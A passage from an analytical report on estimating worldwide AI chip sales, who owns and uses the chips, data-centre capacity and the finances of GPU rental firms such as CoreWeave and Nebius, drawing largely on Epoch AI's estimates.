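Estimates of Google's spending on TPUs have to rely on Broadcom's accounts. In its 2024 financial year, Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI chips and networking equipment. Its executives said that custom AI chips made up about 65 to 70% of its AI revenue, or $8 to 8.5 billion. Meta, the other main customer, spent $987 million with Broadcom, so Google spent about $7 to 7.5 billion. Similar reasoning gives around $12 billion for 2025.

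To turn this into a number of chips, Epoch AI estimates what each TPU costs to make, from its dies, memory, packaging and other parts, and then adds Broadcom's profit:

price to Google = production cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's gross margin)

Ironwood costs about $5,000 to make. At a 60% margin, Google would pay $5,000 ÷ 0.4, or $12,500, close to the model's middle estimate of $12,000. Two other published estimates are $12,000 and $13,000, but a semiconductor research firm put the price at $8,000. At that price, the same money would have bought 50% more chips than at $12,000.

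Epoch AI must also judge which TPUs Broadcom was making at any given time, and it relies heavily on conversations with experts to do so. When it revised the model in January 2026 to assume a faster switch to newer TPUs, its estimate of the number of chips rose by only 5%, but its estimate of their total computing power rose by 36%.

A single disclosure from Amazon now replaces most of the modelling of its chip numbers. In February 2026 the company announced that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which could mean that they had arrived or that they were running. Epoch AI had previously estimated 2.5 million, mainly from evidence about Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic. In the notes to its earlier data, Epoch AI was relatively confident that shipments had exceeded 2 million. Its estimate was 1.8 times the disclosed figure, either because Rainier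 held a larger share of all Trainium2 chips than Epoch AI had assumed or because it held fewer chips than it seemed to. Estimates for companies that disclose nothing could be wrong by as much.

For Huawei, one of those companies, Epoch AI combines other analysts' counts. Its best estimate for 2025 is 200,000 of the older Ascend 910B chips and 600,000 of the 910C. This estimate mostly follows SemiAnalysis, whose work Epoch AI considers the most detailed. The research firm Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department gave a total of 200,000, perhaps because it counted only chips made entirely within China.

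Epoch AI converts its own figures into 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. Bernstein's figures would give about 390,000, well below that interval. The interval therefore looks too narrow, and Epoch AI warns against taking its ranges for Huawei's chip numbers too literally.

The estimate of AMD's sales uses revenue and prices, as Nvidia's does, but is based on less data. AMD disclosed more than $5 billion in AI GPU revenue for 2024 and has said little about individual quarters. The annual report of Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, gives the number of chips sold. After excluding small chips for other devices, Epoch AI estimates that Cambricon sold about 110,000 AI chips in 2025, equivalent to fewer than 30,000 H100e.

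### The world total

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100e, which included Nvidia's sales only up to October 2025. Those chips would draw over 10 gigawatts at full load, not counting the rest of the servers and buildings. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, more than half of it during that year. The number of chips was also about 20 million, so the average chip was about as fast as an H100.

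Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, gives the computing power each designer shipped in the last quarter of 2025. The table's other columns add up Epoch AI's estimates for each designer through the end of that year, so they are approximate.

| Designer | Shipped in Q4 2025 (H100e) | Share of quarter | Total to end of 2025 (H100e) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% | 13.6 million | 66% |
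| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% | almost 4 million | 19% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% | 1.2 million | 6% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% | 1.0 million | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% | 0.7 million | 3% |

Epoch AI estimates Google's total at 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e. That range makes Nvidia's share uncertain by a few percentage points, but Nvidia is clearly still ahead.

TPU shipments have grown quickly since then. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined computing power of 2 million H100e, half that of all the TPUs sold by the end of 2025. The number of chips rose by about 65% from the previous quarter and their computing power doubled, so the average TPU became about 20% faster. At around 2.5 H100e, it was slightly faster than Ironwood (2.33 H100e), which suggests that Broadcom had begun to ship a faster generation.

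### How fast sales are growing

Epoch AI has published two growth rates that seem to conflict. One is 3.3 times a year since 2022, or doubling every seven months. The other is 2.5 times a year since 2024, or doubling every nine months.

If sales grow by a factor of g each year, the doubling time follows from the formula:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g

If quarterly sales grow by a factor of g = 3.3 a year, they double every 7.0 months (12 × 0.693 ÷ 1.194). If g = 2.5, they double every 9.1 months (12 × 0.693 ÷ 0.916). Three years of growth would multiply quarterly sales by 36 at the faster rate and by 16 at the slower rate.

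Both rates measure growth in the computing power of the chips sold each quarter. Epoch AI presents the 3.3 figure as growth in total available capacity, but it calculated the rate by fitting a line to quarterly sales. The rates differ mainly because they cover different years. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT, quarterly sales grew about sixfold, according to Epoch AI. One year of sixfold growth and two years of 2.5-fold growth multiply sales by 37.5, an average of 3.3 times a year.

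The newer figure of 2.5 is therefore the better guide to current growth. The 3.3 figure has a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, the lower end of which is close to 2.5. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a pause between two GPU generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin GPUs by July 2026.

The total stock of chips can grow at a different rate from sales. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the stock tripled while annual additions rose 2.7-fold. If the stock reached 20 million H100e, it must have been about 6.7 million a year earlier, so companies added about 13.3 million in 2025. They would have added about 4.9 million in 2024, leaving only 1.7 million from earlier years. The stock grew faster than sales because so little of it came from before the 2023 surge.

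This effect fades as the stock gets larger. If yearly sales grew 2.5-fold again in 2026, they would add about 33 million H100e and multiply the stock by about 2.7. Li's finding that total 8-bit speed rose 2.6-fold in a year fits this well. If sales followed the same trend from the 4.5 million H100e sold in the last quarter of 2025, the world total would reach about 42 million by the end of September 2026, and third-quarter sales would be about 9 million. The 2 million H100e of TPUs would be 22% of those sales, almost exactly Google's share at the end of 2025.

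Spending has grown more slowly than computing power because newer chips are better value. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that, after inflation, each dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more speed every year since 2023. At that rate, if computing power grew 2.5 times a year, spending would need to grow only about 1.7 times a year. Value hardly changed before mid-2024, and most of the improvement came when buyers switched to Blackwell.

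### What the totals leave out

The totals measure sales, so they include chips that have since failed or been retired. This makes little difference so far, because even if every chip sold before 2024 had stopped working, the total at the end of 2025 would be only about 8% lower.

The delay between sale and use affects the computing power in use much more than the retirement of old chips does, because so many of the chips are new. With the three-month delay mentioned earlier, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. A six-month delay would leave about 12 million, since companies sold around 8 million in the second half of the year. A shortage of power or buildings could lengthen the delay.

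Epoch AI's count leaves out some AI chips. Meta has installed hundreds of thousands of chips of its own design, most probably much slower than an H100, and Microsoft, Intel and startups such as Cerebras and Groq also make AI chips. Epoch AI thinks the designers it leaves out account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power in total, partly because another large designer would be noticeable in the supply of memory and packaging.

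The estimates also leave out gaming GPUs, although people use them to run small models and some researchers train on them. Close to 90% of Nvidia's revenue in recent years has come from data centres, and the rest includes chips for cars and professional graphics as well as games. Gaming GPUs are also less suitable for large AI jobs, so leaving them out probably has little effect on estimates of the leading developers' computing power.

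GPUs smuggled into China are already part of the world total, because Nvidia records revenue when it sells a GPU to the first buyer. But records of that sale don't show where the GPU ended up, so Huang's figure of 4 million Hoppers sold outside China may include some that are now in China.

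## Estimating who owns the chips and who uses them

The company that buys an AI chip is often not the one that runs models on it. At the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own the site, Oracle buys the chips, and OpenAI rents and uses them. As far as Epoch AI knows, OpenAI has no stake in the site. Each GPU there therefore has a host, an owner and a user, and all three could include it when they describe how much AI computing they have. The chain can be longer, as when Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and rents them out to its own customers.

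Adding the chips one company owns to the chips another uses can count some chips twice. Anthropic rents many of its chips from Google, so those chips count toward Google's fleet by ownership and Anthropic's by use. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025 and Anthropic used about 1.2 million, but together they had fewer than 6.2 million because some chips are in both totals.

An AI developer's fleet can change without any chips being moved, as happened at Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 280,000 H100e. SpaceX owns the site, and its AI developer, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), used all of it until May 2026, when Anthropic agreed to rent the whole site. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e by the middle of the year, of which about 1.1 million remained for SpaceXAI. Adding SpaceX's 1.4 million to an estimate of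 the chips Anthropic uses would count Colossus 1 twice.

Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) avoids double counting by assigning GPUs only to the company that owns or operates them, not to its tenants. Epoch AI keeps separate databases of owners and users, but chips can still be counted twice within a single list. In April 2026 it found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips under both Oracle and "Other", which had raised the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%.

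### How Epoch AI estimates ownership

Ownership estimates divide up the chip sales described in the previous section. Custom chips are easy to assign. Epoch AI attributes all TPUs sold up to the end of 2025 to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. From 2026 some TPUs will belong to Anthropic, which has ordered $21 billion worth from Broadcom. Broadcom's target of one gigawatt for the year would be about 600,000 Ironwood chips, or 1.4 million H100e.

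Nvidia has many more customers and doesn't disclose each one's share, but it does tell investors roughly how much of its data centre revenue comes from the largest. For most of 2025 it said that "large cloud service providers" accounted for about 50%. Epoch AI takes this to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, but not Meta, which had no cloud business. In the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia gave a figure of slightly over 50% for all five. The percentage hardly changed, but it now included Meta, so the hyperscalers' share had fallen.

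Analysts' estimates help divide this total among the companies. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's revenue up to January 2025 to Microsoft, 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Google. These are shares of all revenue, including gaming, so Epoch AI divides them by 0.88, the fraction of revenue that came from data centres. Omdia estimated the number of chips instead and ranked the companies similarly for 2024, with 485,000 Hopper GPUs for Microsoft, 224,000 for Meta, 196,000 for Amazon, 169,000 for Google and 125,000 for Oracle.

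A company's capital spending provides a check on estimates of its share of Nvidia's revenue, at least if it mostly buys Nvidia chips. If Meta had still accounted for 11% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2025, Nvidia's share of Meta's capital spending would have fallen that year, just as Meta was investing more in AI. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%. Oracle spent about half as much as Meta, but it leases its buildings and puts most of its money into equipment, so Epoch AI estimated its share at somewhat more than half of Meta's. The check works badly for Google, which also builds data centres for TPUs, and for Amazon, whose spending includes warehouses.

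| Company | Share of Nvidia's data centre revenue, 2024 | Share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | about 5% | 7–8% |

Hyperscalers also get more chips for their money. If they make up half of the market and pay 10% less than everyone else, the average price is 95% of the full price, so they get about 6% more chips per dollar than the average customer (0.95 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.06).

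Counting all types of chip, Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It estimates that Google owned the most, about 5 million H100e or a quarter of the total, with about 3.7 million from TPUs and 1.2 million from Nvidia GPUs. Meta owned about 2.3 million. For the end of 2024, the same method gives Meta about 600,000 H100e in Nvidia chips alone, which suggests that it reached Zuckerberg's target.

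The split of chips between companies is less certain than the total. Epoch AI based its 2025 split on older analyst estimates, which it adjusted to fit Nvidia's remarks, so an overestimate for Amazon would probably mean an underestimate for another hyperscaler.

### From electricity to chips

OpenAI rents nearly everything it uses, so data on who owns chips is little help in estimating how many it uses. But OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of its computing, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Dividing that capacity by the power each chip needs gives the number of chips.

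Running a chip takes more power than its specification lists, because the server's CPUs, memory and fans also draw power, as does the network. An H100 server draws 1,275 watts per GPU. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, which brings the total to about 1,453 watts. CoreWeave's accounts support this figure. In 2024 the company added 197,000 GPUs, nearly all Hoppers, and 290 megawatts of capacity, which is 1,472 watts per GPU.

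A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e. One megawatt can run about 688 H100e on Hoppers or 1,210 H100e on GB200s, so the estimate depends heavily on which chips OpenAI has. The fleet would be 1.3 million H100e if all 1.9 gigawatts ran Hoppers and 2.3 million if they all ran GB200s.

OpenAI hasn't published its mix of chips. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia was selling at the time, with a delay for installation, and that OpenAI kept its older chips because it rents under long contracts. This gives about 1.48 Hoppers for every Blackwell GPU at the end of 2025:

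- Power: 1.48 × 1,453 + 2,090 = about 4,240 watts
- Computing power: 1.48 × 1 + 2.53 = 4.01 H100e
- H100e per megawatt: 4.01 ÷ 0.00424 = about 945

Multiplying 1,900 megawatts by 945 gives about 1.80 million H100e. Epoch AI's full model also includes some A100s and samples from the range of each uncertain input. Its median is 1.74 million, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

One of those uncertain inputs is the meaning of "1.9 gigawatts". Epoch AI thinks OpenAI most likely meant IT power, the electricity drawn by the computing equipment alone. The model assigns a 10% chance that the figure covers whole buildings, including cooling and other loads. In that case, if a building draws 1.4 watts for every watt of IT power, only 1.36 gigawatts would go to the computers, enough for about 1.28 million H100e.

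Power alone also understates OpenAI's growth, because newer chips do more work per watt. Its capacity in gigawatts rose 9.5-fold in two years, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that its computing power rose about 17-fold, from 103,000 H100 equivalents.

### From spending to chips

Nobody has published a power figure for Anthropic at the end of 2024, so Epoch AI starts from Anthropic's spending on cloud computing. According to The Information, a technology news site, Anthropic spent $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025.

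The 2024 total can't simply be divided by a price, because Anthropic was renting far more chips in December than in January. Epoch AI draws a growth curve through the two annual totals and reads off the rate of spending at the end of 2024, about $3.58 billion a year. It assumes an average price of $1.95 for an hour of one H100e. A year has 8,760 hours, so:

$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) = about 209,000 H100e

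Using the $2.5 billion total instead would have given only 146,000 H100e, which is closer to Anthropic's average fleet during the year. The rental price matters as much as the growth curve. At $1.50 an hour, the spending rate implied by the growth curve would rent 272,000 H100e, and at $2.50 only 163,000. Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 145,000 to 298,000.

OpenAI is the best test of the two methods because both its power and its spending are available. For the end of 2025, the spending method gives 1.64 million H100e, 6% less than the power method. For the end of 2024, it gives 506,000, about a third more than the power method's 384,000. The 2024 difference is within the error ranges, and OpenAI's power figure for that year was rounded to the nearest 0.1 gigawatts. The close match for 2025 is encouraging but may be partly luck, since either estimate could be wrong by 30% or more.

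The two kinds of evidence agree less closely for Anthropic in 2025. In an internal memo, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of the year, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's spending for the year was only 42% of OpenAI's. OpenAI is a competitor and wrote the memo for its own investors, so Epoch AI uses the estimate with a wide margin for error. Epoch AI assumes that Amazon's Trainium2, which delivers less computing power per watt, accounted for about half of the 1.4 gigawatts, and arrives at 1.19 million H100e.

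Anthropic's spending may have risen late in the year. Epoch AI cites reports that it spent around $3 billion on computing in the first quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $12 billion. If the fleet was still about 1.19 million H100e, that comes to $1.15 per H100e-hour. This price is low but believable for a fleet with so many Trainium chips and TPUs, which are cheaper to rent than Nvidia GPUs.

There is also direct evidence from the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, which held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips (470,000 H100e) at the end of 2025. Anthropic was also renting large numbers of TPUs and Nvidia GPUs elsewhere, so a total far below 1 million is unlikely, though this evidence is not enough to confirm the total of 1.19 million.

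### What satellite images and permits reveal

The evidence about New Carlisle comes from Epoch AI's database of individual data centres. Epoch's researchers use satellite images to find large sites and follow their construction. AI data centres look much like warehouses, except that they have cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation around them.

The cooling equipment is the best guide to how many chips are inside, because almost all the electricity they use turns into heat. Epoch AI has worked out how much heat a cooling unit can remove from the type of unit and the number and size of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. IT power then follows from:

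IT power = number of cooling units × capacity of each unit ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies.

At one building of Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the images show seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The model gives them a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which can carry away about 212 megawatts of heat by the usual industry conversion of 4,396 watts for every three gallons a minute.

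Other estimates are less exact. Where Epoch AI could compare the model with another source, such as a known number of chips, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of the other figure. The worst errors come from misidentifying the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the model doesn't work on them.

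Permits help fill these gaps. Backup generators run on diesel, so American data centres normally need an air quality permit, and the application often lists the generators and the number of buildings planned. The application can become outdated if the owner changes its plans, while a satellite image shows only what is already there. Epoch AI therefore combines as many sources as it can. For Abilene, it had six sources, which gave estimates of each building's total power between 139 and 190 megawatts, and it settled on 147 megawatts.

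To estimate computing power from electrical power, Epoch AI again has to assume which chips the owner was installing at the time. It also often has to guess who uses them. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 199,000 H100e and lists Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as a "speculative" user.

These methods are most useful for the biggest sites, which are hard to hide. Since August 2024, the record for computing power at a single data centre has doubled about every seven months, according to Epoch AI.

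| Date | Largest data centre | Owner | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | xAI (now SpaceX) | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
| July 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceX | 1,100,000 |

The July figure was a projection when Epoch AI published the list in June. In November, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still listed Colossus 2 as the world's largest. The record for IT power has doubled more slowly, about every ten months, because newer chips need less power for the same speed. Epoch AI doesn't expect a much larger site until the second half of 2027.

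The trend depends on only ten record-setting observations. When Epoch AI varied their sizes and dates within plausible limits, the growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year, with a central estimate of 3.3-fold. Trackers also disagree about the order of the sites. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* says Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to be the first campus to reach one gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies and doesn't publish it, so the reason for the difference is hard to find.

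Adding up the computing power at individual sites can't yet replace the other methods. In early December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its data centre database covered 46% of the AI computing power in operation worldwide, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. Much of the rest is in smaller data centres, which are harder to find.

### From a parent company to its AI laboratory

Google and Meta own far more chips than their AI labs use. To estimate how many Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use, Epoch AI first subtracts from each company's total the chips that weren't running yet.

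Epoch AI estimates that 69% of Google's 5 million H100e, or 3.4 million, were working at the end of 2025. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's AI computing served its cloud business. That half includes businesses' use of the Gemini models, so Epoch AI counts some of it towards DeepMind. It assigns DeepMind 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, which comes to 46% overall, or about 1.58 million H100e.

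The 35% and the 57% are largely guesswork, and the sources conflict. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training and research alone used about 40% of Google's computing power. If the cloud business used 50%, only 10% would remain for search, advertising, YouTube, consumers' use of Gemini and everything else, which seems too little.

The main question for Meta is what share of its chips runs its recommendation models. In 2025 Meta said that most of its capital spending would go to its core business, but that spending covers more than AI chips. Industry analysts guessed that recommendations took 50 to 60% of the GPUs. Epoch AI assumes that Meta's AI laboratory had about half of the working chips, with a range from a third to 80%. It then adds a small amount of rented computing and estimates the laboratory's total at about 1 million H100e.

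The share of chips already working is also uncertain. CoreWeave said in 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it had cut this to weeks. But overheating racks delayed many GB200s by months in early 2025, after cloud companies had received them.

Assuming that every chip has the same typical delay can also give the wrong answer when sales are growing quickly. If two-thirds of chips wait a year before they start work and one-third start immediately, the chips working at the end of 2025 would include all 6.7 million H100e sold by the end of 2024 and a third of the 13.3 million sold during 2025, or about 11 million in total. Applying the typical one-year delay to every chip would give only 6.7 million.

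### The fleets of five developers

Epoch AI published these estimates of what the five developers were using at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100e in use | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Power disclosed by OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Share of Google's fleet |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Power estimated by OpenAI |
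| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Share of Meta's fleet |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Chips at known sites |

The order at the top is uncertain because DeepMind's interval contains OpenAI's entire interval, so DeepMind may well have had more. SpaceXAI was probably last. Its estimate is the most precise because SpaceX has disclosed how many chips of each type it installed. Epoch AI's documentation now puts its total at 635,000, apparently because the model includes a one-in-three chance that part of Colossus 2's second phase was already running.

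Chips count as "in use" if a developer had them available, whether or not it kept them busy. The totals for OpenAI and Anthropic also differ in how they count the chips that cloud companies use to run the two developers' models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models, and Anthropic pays for the chips, so those chips count towards its fleet. Microsoft paid for the chips it used to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, so OpenAI's total probably excludes them. Epoch AI thinks including them could raise OpenAI's total by as much as 25%, which would widen its lead over Anthropic.

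### What changed in 2026

Epoch AI has no comparable table for 2026, but newer disclosures show that these fleets have grown a great deal. In May Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity by the end of the year. If OpenAI filled all its new capacity with chips as efficient as the GB200, it would have 5.5 to 6.7 million H100e, more than three times its total a year earlier. Its plan to triple its spending on computing is consistent with that growth, but the spending and capacity figures are both forecasts.

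Anthropic's actual results are available because it published its accounts before selling shares to the public. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate. At the $1.95 an hour from the 2024 calculation, that would rent about 2.3 million H100e for a year.

However, Anthropic was no longer paying one typical price. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company spent $5 billion on short-term computing that quarter. This probably cost much more per hour. SpaceX, for example, agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google for $920 million a month from October, or about $4.50 per H100e-hour. If Anthropic paid the same for its short-term chips and $1.15 for the rest, it had about 500,000 H100e on short-term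 contracts and 2 million on longer ones. Its average fleet that quarter was therefore probably between 2 and 3 million H100e, around twice as many as at the end of 2025.

Anthropic's commitments are much larger, but they are a poor guide to the chips it has now because much of the money is for capacity that isn't available yet. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, described the company's first filing, and a week later Rijo put the commitments in the amended version at $895.4 billion. The totals may cover different kinds of contract, or Anthropic may have signed more. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, found that by the end of June, Anthropic had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that hadn't started. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the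 year, so it still rented nearly all its computing, although it plans to set up its own data centres.

Anthropic could also lose some of its fleet quickly. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a financial newsletter, reports that Anthropic's two agreements with SpaceX will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything. At the price Google pays, that would rent about 940,000 H100e. From early 2027, either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice. If that happened, Anthropic would have to replace those chips, but SpaceX would still own the same number.

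## Companies that rent out GPUs

Companies that rent out GPUs differ in what they lose when a chip sits idle. A hyperscaler or a neocloud has usually bought the chip and must recover the cost. A reseller rents chips in bulk and rents them out in smaller amounts or for shorter periods, so it still owes rent on an idle chip. A marketplace, such as Vast.ai, matches people who have spare GPUs with people who want them, so it loses only its commission.

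Some companies don't fit neatly into one group. Oracle is a hyperscaler because it sells databases and general cloud services, but its AI business works much like a neocloud's. It leases buildings, spends most of its money on equipment, and rents whole sites such as Abilene to OpenAI.

xAI began building the Colossus data centres for its own use before it became part of SpaceX, which now rents large parts of them to Anthropic and Google. SpaceX has no public cloud that a small company could sign up for, and renting out chips isn't its main business. "Wholesale landlord" describes it better than "neocloud", even though it earns more from renting out chips than most neoclouds do.

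Nvidia sometimes rents back chips that it has sold. It is an ordinary customer when its own engineers use them, and a reseller if it rents them out again. Its September 2025 agreement with CoreWeave is closer to insurance, because Nvidia must pay until April 2032 for any capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others. The order was initially worth $6.3 billion.

### How neoclouds grew out of the shortage

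CoreWeave's founders had worked in commodity trading. They started in 2017 by mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that people could then earn by running calculations on GPUs. Ethereum stopped rewarding miners in September 2022, about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By then CoreWeave was renting out GPUs. It had to buy new chips for large AI jobs, but it had experience running thousands of GPUs and finding power for them.

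Bitcoin miners also moved into AI, using sites that already have large grid connections. Their existing machines can only mine, so they are useless for AI. Core Scientific, an American bitcoin miner, agreed in 2024 to convert some of its sites for CoreWeave. A conversion requires new cooling, backup power and fast networks, but can still be quicker than waiting years for a new grid connection.

Neoclouds also needed chips, and Nvidia decided who got them. CoreWeave, whose revenue was only $16 million in 2022, had bookings in 2023 for more H100s than Google Cloud had. It could therefore attract far larger customers, including companies with plenty of money but too few GPUs. The main one was Microsoft, whose own cloud had nearly run out of H100s. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024 and another customer provided 15%.

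### CoreWeave and Nebius

CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* gives these figures:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $229 million | $1.9 billion | $5.1 billion |
| Net loss | $594 million | $863 million | $1.2 billion |
| Data centres at year end | 10 | 32 | 43 |
| Active power at year end | 70 MW | 360 MW | over 850 MW |

Customers paid more than the data centres cost to run, but the losses grew because chips and debt are expensive. In CoreWeave's adjusted results, which leave out some costs such as share-based pay, about $60 of every $100 of revenue in 2025 remained after running costs. Depreciation, the yearly charge for equipment wearing out or becoming obsolete, was the main reason operating profit was only $13. After interest and tax, the result was a loss of $12.

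Neoclouds often emphasise the first of these measures, adjusted EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). It is useful for checking whether a data centre covers its daily costs, but it leaves out a neocloud's two biggest expenses, the chips and the interest on the money borrowed to buy them.

CoreWeave also publishes its revenue backlog, the amount it expects to earn from contracts that customers have already signed. The backlog grew from $66.8 billion at the end of 2025 to $132.5 billion at the end of September 2026, about ten times CoreWeave's expected revenue for 2026. To earn that money, CoreWeave must buy the chips and get them running on time, and its customers must still be able to pay several years from now.

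The number of customers therefore matters. At the start of 2025, one customer accounted for 85% of CoreWeave's backlog, and by the end of the year none accounted for more than 35%. That is a large improvement, but 35% of the $66.8 billion backlog is still about $23 billion, more than four times CoreWeave's revenue that year.

In August 2026, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said the company's near-term capacity was "effectively sold out" (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*). According to Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, revenue rose to $3.66 billion the next quarter and operating income was $207 million, but interest cost $846 million, or 23% of revenue. CoreWeave owed about $46.9 billion.

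Investors were already nervous. CoreWeave's shares lost more than 40% of their value in October, according to trend's *US-Cloud-Anbieter CoreWeave übertrifft Erwartungen* (2026), and rose by more than 7% after the company reported its results.

Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam, is smaller but growing faster. It came out of the Russian search company Yandex's former parent, which sold its Russian business in 2024. The table compares the two companies' latest results. ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026) is the source for Nebius's net loss, and 第一财经's *Nebius第三季度营收9.81亿美元，同比增长571%* (2026) is the source for its spending plans.

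| Third quarter of 2026 | CoreWeave | Nebius |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.66 billion | $981 million |
| Growth over a year | 168% | 571% |
| Net loss | $709 million | $37.5 million |
| Planned capital spending, 2026 | $37–39 billion | about $27 billion |

Nebius's small loss doesn't mean its business is safer. Much of the equipment it is buying probably isn't running yet, so depreciation hasn't started. It plans to spend $40 billion to $45 billion in 2027, more than twenty times its revenue for the first nine months of 2026, which Telecompaper's *Nebius revenue jumps 571 percent to USD 981 million in Q3* puts at $1.96 billion. Most of the money for that spending has to come from investors, lenders or customers who pay in advance.

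In October Nebius took a 364-day loan from Citi while it waited for better conditions in the market for riskier bonds, according to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026). Such a short loan is cheap to arrange, but Nebius will need to replace it within a year, even if the market hasn't improved.

### Rental contracts and who bears the risk

Most of CoreWeave's customers sign multi-year take-or-pay contracts, which means they pay for a fixed amount of capacity whether or not they use it. The average contract length was about five years at the end of 2025, up from four a year earlier. CoreWeave also rents out GPUs on demand to customers who pay only for the hours they use.

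Suppose a company can reserve 1,000 GPUs for a year at $2.50 an hour each or rent them on demand at $3.50. The reservation costs $21.9 million whether or not the company uses the GPUs. Renting on demand is cheaper if the company needs them less than 71% of the time (2.50 ÷ 3.50), provided they are available when it needs them.

A customer that reserves GPUs has to pay for them even if it has too little work for them, and it still owes the agreed price if market prices fall. The provider gives up extra income if prices rise. It also takes the risk that the customer can't pay, which is higher for a five-year contract with a startup than for one with Microsoft.

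The provider bears most of the risk when it rents on demand, because customers can leave at any time. In return, it can charge more per hour and raise the price when chips are scarce. Customers risk finding no GPUs available.

Spot rentals let a provider earn something from chips that would otherwise be idle. They are cheap because the provider can take the chips back at short notice for someone who pays more. Spot rentals suit a training job that regularly saves its progress. If the job saves every half hour, it loses an average of 15 minutes of work when interrupted, plus the time to restart. They are much less suitable for a chatbot whose users expect an answer within seconds.

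Ordinary rentals don't remove the risk that the chip will be worth little when the contract ends. A customer bears much of that risk under a five-year contract but almost none when renting by the hour.

### What one H100 costs and earns

Suppose a neocloud bought an H100 at 2023 prices. The GPU's share of a server cost about $35,000, and allowing $5,000 for networking brings the total to about $40,000.

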